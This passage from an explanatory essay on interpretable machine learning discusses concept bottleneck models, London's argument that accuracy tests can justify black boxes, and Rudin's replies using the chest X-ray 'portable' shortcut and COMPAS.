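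Pang Wei Koh and colleagues, who introduced the term in 2020, found that these models were competitive with ordinary networks at grading knee X-rays and identifying birds. Correcting wrong concepts made the predictions more accurate. The main drawback is that people usually have to label the concepts in thousands of training images. If they leave out a concept that matters, the model either loses accuracy or passes extra information through the scores for the other concepts. For example, it could learn to output 0.8 or 0.9 for spurs depending on something else in the image, and the second step could use that difference, which would make the label "spurs" misleading.

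The step from pixels to concepts also remains a black box, so a concept bottleneck shows how the network used "bone spurs" but not how it detected them. Concept bottlenecks are even harder to build for language, because nobody can list in advance all the concepts that a system might need to answer any question.

### Whether good test results are enough

Some philosophers and doctors think good evidence that a black box works matters more than an explanation of how it works. Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine already follows this principle. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers are still unsure why lithium stabilizes mood. Doctors were justified in using these drugs because the drugs helped patients. By the same reasoning, a hospital could use a network to read X-rays if careful tests showed it read them accurately.

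Rudin answers that test results can hide serious faults. She cites a network for reading chest X-rays that was using the word "portable" in the images, which describes the type of X-ray machine. Hospitals often use portable machines for patients who are too ill to move, so the word can help predict disease at one hospital but cause errors at another. Rudin says that an interpretable model, or even a post-hoc explainer, would have revealed the fault. Her claim about post-hoc explainers is doubtful, since the attribution maps in Clark and colleagues' experiment could not show which networks relied on a watermark. Testing the network at other hospitals could also reveal such a fault, without explaining its predictions.

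The comparison with drugs also depends on what the test measures. A drug trial measures what happens to people who take the drug, while an accuracy test only compares predictions with past outcomes. The rule that asthma lowers the risk from pneumonia would pass an accuracy test, but a trial in which doctors used the model to decide whom to send home could reveal the danger to patients with asthma. London's argument therefore supports a black box more strongly if it has done well in such a trial than if it has only done well on old records.

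Rudin adds that people often have to combine a prediction with facts the model does not have. COMPAS does not use the seriousness of the current charge, so judges are supposed to consider it separately, but Rudin suspects that many do not know it is left out. A published formula would make the omission obvious. With a complex network, even a well-tested one, people may find it hard to tell how much the prediction already reflects a given fact.

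She proposes that for some high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require sellers to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Under the stricter rule, the EBM would replace TabICL in heart-attack screening if regulators treated a difference of 0.001 as equal performance. An accurate X-ray network could stay in use until someone built a readable alternative. Breiman's diabetes data would be a harder case, because the regulator would have to decide whether being able to read the tree was worth about one extra mistake per hundred patients.
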